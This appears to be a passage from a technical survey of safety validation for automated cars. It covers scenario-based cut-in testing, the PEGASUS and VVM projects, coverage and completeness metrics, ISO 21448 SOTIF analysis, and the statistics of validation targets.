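PEGASUS assigned a different job to each of the three places where a car can be tested. Simulation covers all the logical scenarios. Software automatically varies the parameters to look for the worst cases, then for the borders of the region where the car fails. In the cut-in, the border might lie between gaps of 15 and 20 metres at a relative speed of −30 km/h. The tester would learn more from finer steps near that border than from another thousand easy runs.

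The simulator has to reproduce both the van's position and what the car's sensors would report. Bosch built radar and camera models for this purpose, with effects such as a limited field of view and vehicles hidden behind others. If the simulated radar detects the van sooner than a real one would, the car will pass runs that it would fail on the road.

Testers run a selection of the scenarios on a proving ground, including critical cases found in simulation and tests that regulations require. Steininger describes cut-in tests there that use automated traffic vehicles with safety drivers aboard and a soft target that the car can hit without serious damage. The testers then compare the measurements with a simulation of the same run. A close match gives some reason to trust the simulator on runs that nobody drove, especially cut-ins similar to those tested.

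Testers on public roads can choose the route, weather and time of day, but they cannot make a van cut in. PEGASUS did not directly link these drives to the list of logical scenarios. The testers watch for unexpected events, which go into the database and can be replayed in simulation.

The cut-in runs do not test how a highway chauffeur hands control back to a person. The federal road research institute, BASt, therefore ran separate trials with drivers on motorways around Cologne and Bonn to see how traffic density affected their takeovers.

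### What the results can support

A car that passed all 3,696 runs would have shown that it can handle these cut-ins in this simulator, but not how safe it is on the motorway. Speh and colleagues report that the partners looked for a single number for how safe an automated car is and could not find one. The partners could not guarantee that the list of scenarios was complete, or establish how likely each concrete scenario was, so they could not convert test results into crashes per kilometre.

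Part of the trouble is that an automated car changes the traffic around it. Bosch expects a highway chauffeur to keep the legal following distance more strictly than people do. Other drivers will then see more room in front of it and cut in more often, so a frequency taken from human traffic would be too low. Speh and colleagues break the probability of a crash into three factors:

P(crash) = P(potentially critical situation) × P(it becomes critical) × P(crash once it is critical)

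Cut-in tests mainly estimate the last factor. The other two depend on how the car drives before the danger appears. Good drivers defuse many situations by looking ahead, but no one has counted how many, so there is no human figure to compare with the car's.

This is a serious problem for any method that multiplies a pass rate by a frequency from traffic records. Developers can still use the tests to compare two versions of the software on the same runs. Once a car is on the road, its own records will show how often people cut in on it.

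PEGASUS also produced a safety argument. According to Speh and colleagues, it gives reasons why the method is suitable for producing evidence about a car. Some PEGASUS partners misread it as arguing that the tested car was safe. Each piece of evidence depends on the assumptions of the test that produced it. The cut-in runs assume a straight, dry road, so no number of them can support a claim about motorways in general. Bosch calls this kind of overreach an "unfounded argument".

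Steininger concluded that no valid statistical proof is possible before the car goes on sale. The manufacturer has to keep monitoring and improving it afterwards.

### From the motorway to the city

Two German projects continued the work, and *From safety argumentation to an assurance framework* (Mosebach, 2022) describes how they divided it. SET Level (2019–2022) developed an open architecture for simulation and testing, so that engineers could combine models, tools and scenario databases from different sources. VVM (2019–2023) worked on the safety argument and the test methods. *Next development step for safety assessment of L4/5 vehicles within PEGASUS-Family* (Galbas, 2020) presents criticality analysis, the study of what makes traffic dangerous, as a core element of that argument.

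VVM dealt with city traffic, where the scene is harder to describe than on a motorway. A motorway has few objects beside the road, but a city street has buildings, trees, bus shelters and street lamps, any of which may hide a pedestrian. The version of the layer model that Scholtes and colleagues wrote within VVM therefore gives roadside structures their own layer. Layer 4 also had to include parked cars, people standing still and rubbish bins, because all of them might move.

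In one of their examples, two cars approach a junction and cannot see each other. One has right of way and is signalling a left turn across the other's path, but the other driver can't see the indicator. If the cars exchange messages, the warning may still arrive, and layer 6 covers whether it does. The cut-in can be tested without that layer, but a test of this junction would be missing an essential fact.

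City scenarios involve more kinds of object and more relationships between them, so ordinary sentences become a weak starting point. Mosebach shows four levels of scenario, adding a machine-readable formal description to the three in PEGASUS. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) turns the six layers into an ontology of urban traffic, a formal vocabulary of objects, their properties and the relations between them. With this vocabulary, software can check that a scenario makes sense before anyone chooses its numerical values.

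VVM also divided the safety argument into three parts: the behaviour society and the law require, the behaviour engineers specify and test under controlled conditions, and the car's behaviour on real roads. A cut-in run belongs to the second part. It can show that the car brakes as specified, but not that the specified braking is enough or that real vans behave like the simulated one.

Mosebach's 2022 overview of related work also mentions SUNRISE, a European project. According to the overview, researchers across these efforts still had to agree on how to break scenarios down for different test tools and how to handle limits on acceptable risk that differ between countries.

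## Measuring how much of the domain the tests cover

The PEGASUS partners could not guarantee that their list of scenarios was complete. Even with a complete list, a tester could run every scenario and still try only a few of the speeds, gaps and weather conditions that each one allows.

*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes completeness from coverage. A list of scenario categories is either complete or incomplete, and it is complete if it adequately captures every driving situation relevant to a particular use. Coverage is the extent to which a set of scenarios or parameter values represents a defined domain or list, so it can be 40% or 95%. Nobody can list every possible gap between two cars, so they ask for completeness only of the categories, such as "cut-in", and for coverage of the values within them.

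### Trying to prove the list incomplete

A tester cannot measure completeness by counting, because nobody has thought of the missing situations. Glasmacher and colleagues instead write an argument that the list is complete, then look for evidence against each step. They use goal structuring notation, a type of diagram in which smaller claims support a main claim and evidence supports the smallest claims.

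The top claim is that the list is complete for a given system and ODD. Glasmacher and colleagues split this claim along the six layers of the scene description, with one claim about the road, another about roadside structures, and so on. They split the claim about moving objects again, because their scheme describes traffic as base scenarios and combinations of them. A base scenario is an elementary relation between the ego vehicle and one other road user, such as following a car or crossing a cyclist's path. The claim about moving objects therefore holds if the base scenarios include every elementary relation and their combinations produce all other traffic.

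Any of these splits could be a mistake. For each one, the researchers state a counter-hypothesis, the opposite of what they hope to show, and look for evidence that it is true. For the base scenarios, the counter-hypothesis is that some relation between two road users fits none of them. One example from real traffic would confirm it, and they would have to add a base scenario or change the split. If the evidence refutes the counter-hypothesis, they accept the split. In practice, this often means only that they searched for a counterexample and found none, so the support for the split depends on how thorough the search was.

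Some of these searches need only engineering knowledge. Radar cannot detect colour, so a list that ignores the colour of cars may still be complete for a system that relies on radar. Other searches need recorded traffic, because no expert can foresee every way road users move around one another. Regulators, simulation engineers and customers can also raise concerns, which the researchers break down and test in the same way.

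Glasmacher and colleagues tested the method on inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban junctions. They wrote a detection rule for each type of base scenario. Each rule had to describe what the scenario is, because a category like "anything that is not a vehicle" would match whatever turned up, and the test could never fail. The rules detected 59,253 base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings.

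The search therefore found no counterexample, but it used recordings of only four junctions, which provide no evidence about motorways. Glasmacher and colleagues call the dataset far from complete for any reasonable ODD. They also left out perception and assumed a system that responds only to the movement of other road users, so glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera would not count as a separate situation. When they rebuilt the recorded movements from the parameters in their categories, they found small differences, but could not judge whether these mattered without simulating a particular car.

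A complete list may become incomplete as new kinds of road user and new road layouts appear. Glasmacher and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the list with current traffic.

### Counting combinations of values

A useful coverage measure should be a percentage that can reach 100%. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes this requirement from earlier work on testing robots. Distance driven does not meet it because there is no total distance to divide by, and the number of failures found does not meet it because nobody knows how many failures there are.

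Running every full combination of values soon becomes impractical as parameters are added, so combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, sets a smaller target. The tester chooses a number t and tries to include every combination of values for any t parameters:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that occur in at least one run ÷ all possible combinations of t values

For pairs of values in the cut-in, with its 11 gaps, 8 ego speeds, 7 relative speeds and 6 lane-change times, the total is

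11×8 + 11×7 + 11×6 + 8×7 + 8×6 + 7×6 = 377

Each run contains six of these pairs, one for each choice of two parameters. The gap and the ego speed alone have 88 pairs, and a run can contain only one of those, so covering every pair takes at least 88 runs. If they are well chosen, 88 runs are enough. The table compares targets of different strength, and the last column gives the scores of runs A, B and C from the previous section, all at 110 km/h.

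| Target | Combinations to hit | Fewest runs | Score of runs A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 32 | 11 | 28% |
| Every pair of values | 377 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Every triple of values | 1,942 | at least 616 | 0.6% |
| Every full combination | 3,696 | 3,696 | 0.08% |

A coverage figure therefore means nothing until the tester states which combinations it counts.

*ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that chooses scenarios for driving tests. An engineer first lists the categories and marks impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road. The tool then picks each new scenario to add as many unseen combinations as it can. For the cut-in, the engineer would mark the 264 runs in which the ego vehicle reaches the van before the van reaches the lane line. All 377 pairs would remain, because each also occurs in a run that is a proper cut-in.

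Testing conditions in pairs or triples makes sense if most faults depend on only a few conditions at once. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of real software in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of failures. Those studies did not concern driving, and a fault can still depend on more parameters than the tests combine.

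This can easily happen with the cut-in. Its danger depends on the time to collision when the van reaches the line, which is determined by the gap, the relative speed and the lane-change time together. These three parameters have 462 combinations, and 88 runs can include at most 88 of them. A car that crashes only in conditions like run B, with a 20-metre gap, a relative speed of −30 km/h and a three-second lane change, could pass a set of tests with 100% pair coverage.

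Stepped values also leave gaps between the steps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a way to fill them. Combinatorial testing chooses an interval for each parameter, and random sampling then picks a value inside it, often according to how common each value is on real roads.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* points out that a tester who finds every dangerous run in a logical scenario cannot claim to have covered the functional scenario above it. For example, testing every gap in a cut-in scenario's range of 10 to 60 metres would miss a van that cuts in at 5 metres.

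### Comparing the scenarios with recorded traffic

Testers who take their scenarios from recordings need to know whether they have recorded enough and whether they have used everything relevant in the recordings. De Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO define a type of coverage for each question. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, so a collection with no night driving would score badly. Type II coverage measures whether the scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the recordings, and it would be low if the collection left out every recorded overtaking manoeuvre.

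Their Type I measure attaches tags to scenarios. A tag is a short label such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane", and the full set of tags should follow from the ODD. The tester chooses a number n of scenarios that would be enough for each pairing of a tag with a category. The score is

tag coverage = sum over all pairings of min(n, scenarios in the category with that tag) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

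The minimum caps each pairing's count at n, so a common pairing can't make up for a rare one. A thousand cut-ins involving trucks count for no more than n would.

De Gelder and colleagues tested their measures on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of over 100,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Pairing each category with each of 18 tags gave 180 combinations. Each combination contained at least ten scenarios, so coverage was 100% for n = 10.

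For n = 100, their published counts give a score of about 97%, with nine pairings falling short. Eight of the nine involve the ego vehicle changing lanes while another vehicle is alongside it or also changing lanes. The rarest pairing has 12 scenarios, compared with 102,308 for following a car that cruises ahead. The average does not show that the data are thinnest where two vehicles move sideways at once.

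For Type II, the simplest measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario:

time coverage = moments with at least one scenario ÷ all recorded moments

On highD, the score was about 75%. In the other quarter, the ego vehicle either had no other vehicles around it or had none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the score to 100%.

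Another measure looks at road users instead of moments:

actor coverage = relevant road users with a main part in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant road users

The tester decides which road users are relevant, for example all those that come within a certain distance. For vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead, actor coverage on highD was 100%. It fell substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind. None of the ten categories has a vehicle two lanes away as a main actor. A stricter version also measures how much of each road user's time near the ego vehicle is spent as part of a scenario, and its scores were generally a little lower.

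De Gelder and colleagues explain how these scores can mislead. A list with only two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would give 100% time coverage but describe almost nothing. The score rises when software detects scenarios that aren't there and falls when it misses real ones. Glasmacher and colleagues' check on inD also measures time coverage, so it has the same weakness. At a junction with several cars, a second of traffic can pass even if only one car fits a base scenario.

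The two types also conflict. Adding categories accounts for more of the recordings, but each new category tends to be rare, so the same recordings contain too few examples of it for each tag. De Gelder and colleagues do not specify what score would be good enough.

### When to stop collecting

A team that records traffic also has to decide when it has recorded enough. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treated this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of coupons. Each recorded scenario is a draw, and its category is the coupon.

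Suppose there are N equally common categories and k of them are still missing. The next scenario belongs to a missing category with probability k/N, so the team waits N/k draws on average for the next new one. Adding the waits from the first category to the last gives

average number of draws = N/N + N/(N−1) + … + N/2 + N/1

For 50 categories, this comes to about 225 draws. On average, finding the first 25 categories takes about 34 draws, and finding the last one takes 50.

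Seeing every category at least once takes far longer when some are rarer than others, as real categories are. Ten equally common categories would take about 29 draws on average. In de Gelder and colleagues' highD data, merging into an occupied lane accounts for 819 of about 237,500 scenarios, or one in 290, so seeing that category once would take about 290 draws on average. A category that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios would take 100,000 draws on average, however few other categories there are.

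Hauer and colleagues also allow for a category that nobody has seen yet by adding an imaginary one with a chosen probability p. They simulate the collection many times, each time drawing scenarios until every category has turned up, including the imaginary one. They then find the number of draws by which 95% of the simulated collections were finished. A team that has collected that many scenarios can be 95% confident that it has seen every category more common than p.

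*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with 15 or 45 artificial categories, a team needs about 3,000 scenarios for p = 1 in 1,000 and about 30,000 for p = 1 in 10,000. The formula for a clean driving record in Kalra and Paddock's report, 2.996 ÷ p, gives nearly the same numbers, 2,996 and 29,960. When one category is much rarer than the rest, the number of scenarios needed depends almost entirely on how long that category takes to appear.

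Roßberg and colleagues then applied the method to highD. They trained a neural network to sort three-second clips of traffic into a fixed number of groups, which served as the categories. The network sorted 9,841 clips into 64, 128 or 253 groups, and the number of scenarios needed for p = 1 in 1,000 rose steeply with the number of groups.

| Number of categories | Scenarios needed for 95% confidence, p = 1 in 1,000 |
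|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the number of categories matters, which contradicts Hauer and colleagues. Both results can hold if the rarest category determines how many clips are needed, because finer sorting creates very small categories. A category containing just one of the 9,841 clips would by itself require about 29,500 draws, close to the figure for 128 categories. By this standard, there were enough clips for the 64-category list but only about a third of the number required for the 128-category list.

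The real requirement is probably higher, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that keeping lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, while lane changes are much rarer on real motorways. Their figures are also approximate, because they ran only 100,000 simulations when the full number would have been in the trillions. They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Using fewer categories requires less data but may group dissimilar situations together.

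The method also assumes that each scenario is an independent draw from all the traffic that matters. A hundred thousand vehicles filmed at six places don't meet this assumption, because more filming there can't add a type of road that none of the six has. If the 59,253 base scenarios from inD were independent draws from all city traffic, the share of unclassifiable relations would be below about one in 20,000, with 95% confidence. But the scenarios come from four junctions, so the figure applies at best to those four.

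### Graphs and automatic labels

Tags treat each feature of a scene separately, but danger often comes from the relations between several vehicles. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a scene as a graph in which each road user is a node and each edge is a relation, such as following, driving alongside or approaching from the opposite direction. Mühlenstädt and Bause drew 18 small graphs by hand for common patterns, including cut-ins, platoons and a car with one vehicle ahead and another beside it. Software searches each full scene for these patterns.

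One study compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, which test cars recorded in six US cities, with 2,050 scenes generated for the study in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts out of the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle simply following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

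The simulated scenes had too much of the easiest pattern and too little of the harder ones. Even where both sets contained a pattern, some common speeds were almost absent from the simulation. For example, when a car had one vehicle ahead and another beside it, the simulation had almost no scenes with the neighbouring vehicle travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. Testers can use the comparison to see where to add simulated scenes, which a single percentage would not show them. The scenes came from a script that generated traffic largely at random, so the gaps do not count against CARLA itself.

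Across both datasets, the 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes, so more than a third of the road users did not belong to any pattern. The traffic may have been unusual, or the list of patterns may have been too short. Mühlenstädt and Bause also report gaps for pairs of patterns that occur together, but these are hard to interpret because some pairs involve patterns, such as merging, that are not on their list of 18.

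Computing coverage requires labelled scenarios. Labelling a scene takes a person 10 to 15 minutes, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro. SCOUT's system looks for 68 types of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path, taken from a large US study of everyday driving.

SCOUT is a small network that labels recorded driving scenes from data the vehicle's own perception software has already computed. It learned to reproduce the labels of a much larger model that processes images and text. The large model was trained on 8,000 of 10,000 scenes that already had labels, and it then labelled another 80,000 for SCOUT to learn from. On 2,000 test scenes, the large model had an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and misses, and a perfect labeller scores 1.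 SCOUT took 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 69.4 for the large model.

The labeller is fast enough to make labelling a fleet's recordings practical, but its accuracy scores partly measure agreement between programs, because the 10,000 reference labels came mostly from an automatic tool designed by experts. Errors also distort coverage most for rare or missing scenarios. If a type of conflict never occurred in 90,000 scenes but the labeller wrongly reported it once in every 1,000, the records would contain 90 false examples, and the tester would count that conflict as covered.

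### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Testers raise coverage hoping the extra variety will expose more failures, but the evidence for this is limited and mixed.

The best support comes from Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), who compared combinatorial, search-based and random testing of automated driving functions. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes their findings in a list of work on testing autonomous systems. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to look for more dangerous ones. Combinatorial tests had the highest coverage, and they found all the types of fault in the study when they included every combination of three values. The other two methods could also reveal faulty behaviour, but they did not find every type of fault in every experiment.

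This is evidence for covering triples, which would take at least 616 runs for the cut-in. It does not show that 88 runs covering all pairs would do as well. The test-generation methods being compared also differ in more than their coverage.

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measures behaviour coverage, meaning how varied the situations and actions in the tests are. In the simulation, a car drives along a straight two-lane road 99 metres long while one to five pedestrians move about on or beside it. Franco-Vivo compared six ways of controlling the pedestrians and ran each setup five times, with 100 tests per run. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian got into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

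| How the pedestrian behaves | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any action at random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Starts crossing at a random moment | 5.6% | 29.8% |
| Crosses when the car comes near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Same, but the group chooses one pedestrian to cross | 11.2% | 34.0% |
| Learns by trial and error | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| Plans ahead to get close to the car | 14.1% | 37.0% |

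The pedestrians who acted at random had by far the highest coverage of actions and very high coverage of situations, but produced the fewest interesting tests. Most of their varied behavior was erratic wandering that did not challenge the car.

Part of the pattern arose because Franco-Vivo ended each test as soon as it became interesting, which gave the more effective pedestrians less time to create new situations. He also did not record whether the car passed or failed, and an interesting test only gives the car a chance to fail. Still, the result shows that a tester can raise coverage with behaviour that hardly tests the car.

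In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) studied whether a driving model performs better in scenes that its training data covered well. They trained a model that predicts vehicle paths on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. For each Boston scene, they counted how often the same combination of features, such as a junction with a vehicle ahead, occurred in the Singapore data, and capped the count as in the tag measure. They then multiplied this coverage by a factor that is lower for complicated scenes, and called the result competence.

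As expected, the model's errors tended to be smaller when competence was higher, but the relationship was weak. Competence's correlations with four measures of error were between −0.09 and −0.10, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. Statistical tests suggest the relationship is real, but it is too weak to predict how the model will do in a particular scene.

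Braat and colleagues offer two reasons. A model can do well in a scene it was hardly trained for, for example by staying put behind a stationary car. Their nine features may also have left out whatever made some scenes hard. The measure describes training data and includes complexity, so it is only indirect evidence about test coverage.

None of these three studies kept the number of tests fixed, varied only the coverage and counted the failures. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues point out that broad sets of tests cover many known cases but may miss rare ones, while sets that concentrate on dangerous scenarios are effective but less varied. They propose a combined method that first uses combinations to spread the tests out and then samples parameter values within them.

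On this evidence, a low coverage score is more informative than a high one. It shows which conditions the tests have not reached, so a tester can act on it, whereas a high score gives little information about how many failures remain.

### Who draws the bins

The international standard for this work is ISO 34505, published in 2025. According to the scope published by BSI, it covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases for systems with conditional automation or higher. A test case must include an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. The criteria for evaluating test cases include how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and how well the tests cover the requirements and the operational domain.

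Before anyone can compute such a score, an engineer has to divide each parameter into ranges, often called bins. The *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario* from the test-software company Foretellix lists coverage items in preset ranges, such as the side the other vehicle comes from (left or right) and its starting distance from the ego vehicle. Another engineer could choose different ranges and get a different score from the same runs.

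If the engineer had divided each of the cut-in's four parameters into only two bins, low and high, there would be 24 pairs to cover, and five well-chosen runs would give 100% pair coverage. With the original steps, that would take 88 runs.

Coarse bins also let an easy run count as coverage of a harder one. Suppose "near" means a gap of 10 to 35 metres and "closing fast" means a relative speed of −20 to −30 km/h. A run that starts with a gap of 35 metres at −20 km/h has 6.3 seconds to collision and fills that pair of bins. A second run that starts at 20 metres and −30 km/h has only 2.4 seconds, but it would add nothing to the coverage score because it falls in the same pair.

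A score that combines several measures also depends on how the measures are combined. For instance, the adequacy score in *WM-Cov* (2026) is a weighted sum of coverage for single dimensions and for pairs of dimensions.

The largest gaps come from parameters missing from the calculation. The cut-in assumes a dry road, and an engineer who never considers a wet one would see a score of 100%. Adding a fifth parameter with two values, dry and wet, raises the number of pairs from 377 to 441. The original 88 runs cover only 409 of them, so the score drops to 93%, although the tests and the car have not changed. Making some of the 88 runs wet would bring it back to 100% without adding any runs.

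## Looking for unsafe situations nobody has listed

If an engineer forgets to include wet roads in the test scenarios, a car that skids in the rain can still get a perfect coverage score. Developers look for omissions like this through a separate process, described in ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by an inadequate design rather than a broken part.

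### Harm without a fault

The older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults such as a dead sensor or a software bug. It assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers specified, but a system that has to interpret its surroundings can cause harm without any fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists ways this can happen, including misreading the environment, coping badly with varied sensor input, and making a decision that people nearby do not expect.

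ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which may be a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. It leads to hazardous behaviour only when the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in a scenario that sets it off.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. The first weakness is in perception, because the car's sensors can see little of what a vehicle ahead is carrying. The car therefore does not drop back, and the ice is the triggering condition. The second weakness is in planning, because the designers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. When the ice comes off, the car swerves towards a vehicle in the next lane or starts to skid. In both cases, every part works as designed.

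Putze and colleagues also found that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard and triggering condition both depend on the term. They propose starting from harm, so that a hazard is a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Testers need a definition of this kind to count hazardous behaviour.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

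ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a specification that the current standard replaced, included the same four areas but used "unsafe" where the current edition uses "hazardous".

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer tries to enlarge this area | The developer shrinks this area by improving the car or restricting its use |
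| Unknown | ISO includes this area only for completeness | The developer shrinks this area by searching, as far as reasonable effort allows |

Finding an unsafe scenario moves it from unknown to known, and fixing the car then moves it from unsafe to safe. At the start of development, the sets of known and unknown unsafe scenarios may both be too large. By the end, the developer has to argue that both are small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

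The size of an area would be better measured by how often cars encounter its scenarios and how severe the outcomes are. ISO suggests picturing size as the area's share of all scenarios, which can mislead because one common unsafe scenario may cause more harm than a thousand rare ones.

### From specification to monitoring

ISO uses automatic emergency braking as an example of the process. Engineers first write a specification of what the function should do, which sensors it uses and what its known limits are.

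In the hazard analysis, engineers identify what could go wrong on the road before they look for causes. For example, the car might brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. ISO lets engineers drop a behaviour if the people involved can generally control every resulting hazard, or if no harm would follow. Needless braking meets neither condition, so they keep it and set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will tolerate. Putze and colleagues object that these conditions leave out how often the situation arises, and that a hazard people can "generally" control may still hurt someone.

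Engineers then work back to the causes by searching for triggering conditions. The system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead. Some places paint a picture of a child running into the road to make drivers slow down, and a camera may mistake it for a real child. By thinking of these cases, engineers move them from unknown to known without any driving. Before going on, they must show that the remaining risk can meet the criterion and that no known scenario exposes particular road users to unreasonable risk, so a car that regularly fails to see motorcyclists would not be acceptable even if its average risk were low.

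If the risk is too high, the engineers change the design. They might analyse how the image shifts as the car approaches, since the image of a flat picture shifts differently from that of a standing child, or check the camera against radar. They could also restrict where the function operates. But a change can create a new weakness. In another of ISO's examples, software recognises a skateboarder as a pedestrian, then discards the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. Such a rule might reduce needless braking but cause the car to hit the skateboarder. The engineers therefore return to the specification after every change.

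Engineers next run the known scenarios, first on the sensors, the planning software and the brakes separately, then on the whole system. They might learn that the car ignores the painted child at noon but brakes for it at dusk.

To find unknown scenarios, ISO recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. This may reveal a reflection or a shadow that no one had suggested. Each new situation the car handles also adds to the known safe area.

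The developer then reviews all the evidence and recommends for or against release. Monitoring in use, which ISO added as a separate clause in 2022, checks whether the risk estimate made at release proves correct. A new kind of vehicle or road sign can make a scenario unsafe years after the car passed it in testing.

### One validation target

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk considered tolerable. A validation target is a number that developers can check by testing, such as hours driven without an event. ISO lets developers set the criterion in several ways, for instance by requiring the new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

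Suppose the developer accepts one serious injury from needless braking per 10 million hours of driving. By the zero-event formula used earlier for miles, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take 2.996 ÷ 0.0000001, or about 30 million, hours of driving without such an injury. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years.

If an injury occurs, the developer cannot just drive longer. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that extending a failed test gives an inadequate car another chance to pass by luck. The developer must either start again or have decided beforehand to allow one such event, which would raise the required driving time to about 47 million hours.

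The target also covers only one hazardous behaviour. ISO requires tests to cover the relevant scenarios, known and unknown, so 30 million hours on dry motorways would not be enough.

### Ways to cut the 30 million hours

The most effective way is to count the behaviour instead of the injury. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in one case of needless braking out of five, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of ten such cases, and half of those collisions cause a serious injury. Then one needless braking in 100 injures someone, and the developer can accept one every 100,000 hours:

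accepted braking rate = accepted injury rate ÷ (1/5 × 1/10 × 1/2)

The test shrinks to 300,000 hours, or about four months for the 100-car fleet. An ISO annex includes a calculation of this form with made-up values.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in it. First, each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, so the severity of a collision should depend on what caused the braking as well as on the failure to avoid the collision. Second, several behaviours can cause the same injury, so if needless braking and needless swerving are each allowed to cause all the accepted harm, the car may cause twice that amount. Third, the probabilities depend on the car. A car that works only in traffic jams almost always has someone close behind it, so a probability of being closely followed that was measured in ordinary traffic would be too low.

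Their alternative adds up every known route to the harm:

P(harm) ≤ sum over known routes of P(trigger) × P(behaviour | trigger) × P(hazardous event | behaviour, trigger) × P(harm | all of these)

This corrects the arithmetic, but each probability in the formula needs its own evidence. The formula also holds only if every way harm can occur is on the list, so it leaves out the unknown unsafe area entirely.

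A developer can reduce the driving needed further by testing triggers directly. Suppose recordings show, with 97.5% confidence, that cars meet a painted picture of a child no more than once in 1,000 hours. To keep needless braking for these pictures to at most once in 100,000 hours, the car may brake for no more than one picture in 100. Showing that with 97.5% confidence takes 369 encounters without a mistake, which a proving ground or simulator can supply. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two limits leaves at least 95% confidence in the combined result.

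This assumes that painted children are the only cause of needless braking. Each further trigger needs its own tests and a share of the allowance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends this kind of division, with a separate target for each class of scenario. The 369 encounters would also have to represent all the pictures, roads and lighting the car will meet. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) found that none of the earlier work it reviews examines whether a target met under one triggering condition is also met under another.

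Redundant sensors can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing that a car misses no more than one obstacle in a million takes about 3 million test obstacles. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. The developer can then test each sensor on fewer than 4,000 obstacles. These smaller tests are not enough if one condition, such as heavy spray, can make both sensors miss the same obstacle.

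Betschinske and colleagues review these methods and several others. The table applies some of the others to the same target.

| Method | Effect on the 30 million hours | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 67% confidence, as in ISO's example | About 11 million | A much larger chance of passing a bad car is tolerable |
| Use Bayesian statistics with a starting belief that favours low rates | About 19 million with one standard choice | The car is probably good before testing begins |
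| Drive routes that provoke failures, then correct for the bias | Not yet established for road tests | The route causes the failures, and its conditions have known frequencies |
| Extrapolate from near misses to crashes | Large savings in some studies | Near misses and crashes follow the same statistical pattern |
| Replay old recordings through new software | No new driving for a software change | The sensors are the same, and the replay is realistic |

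The methods in the first two rows reduce the hours needed without providing any more information about the car. Betschinske and colleagues say that raising the confidence level from ISO's 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6, although the formula gives 4.2. The Bayesian saving comes entirely from the starting belief. With a flat starting belief, which treats every rate as equally plausible, the developer again needs 30 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat version until there is an accepted way to turn experience with earlier cars into a starting belief.

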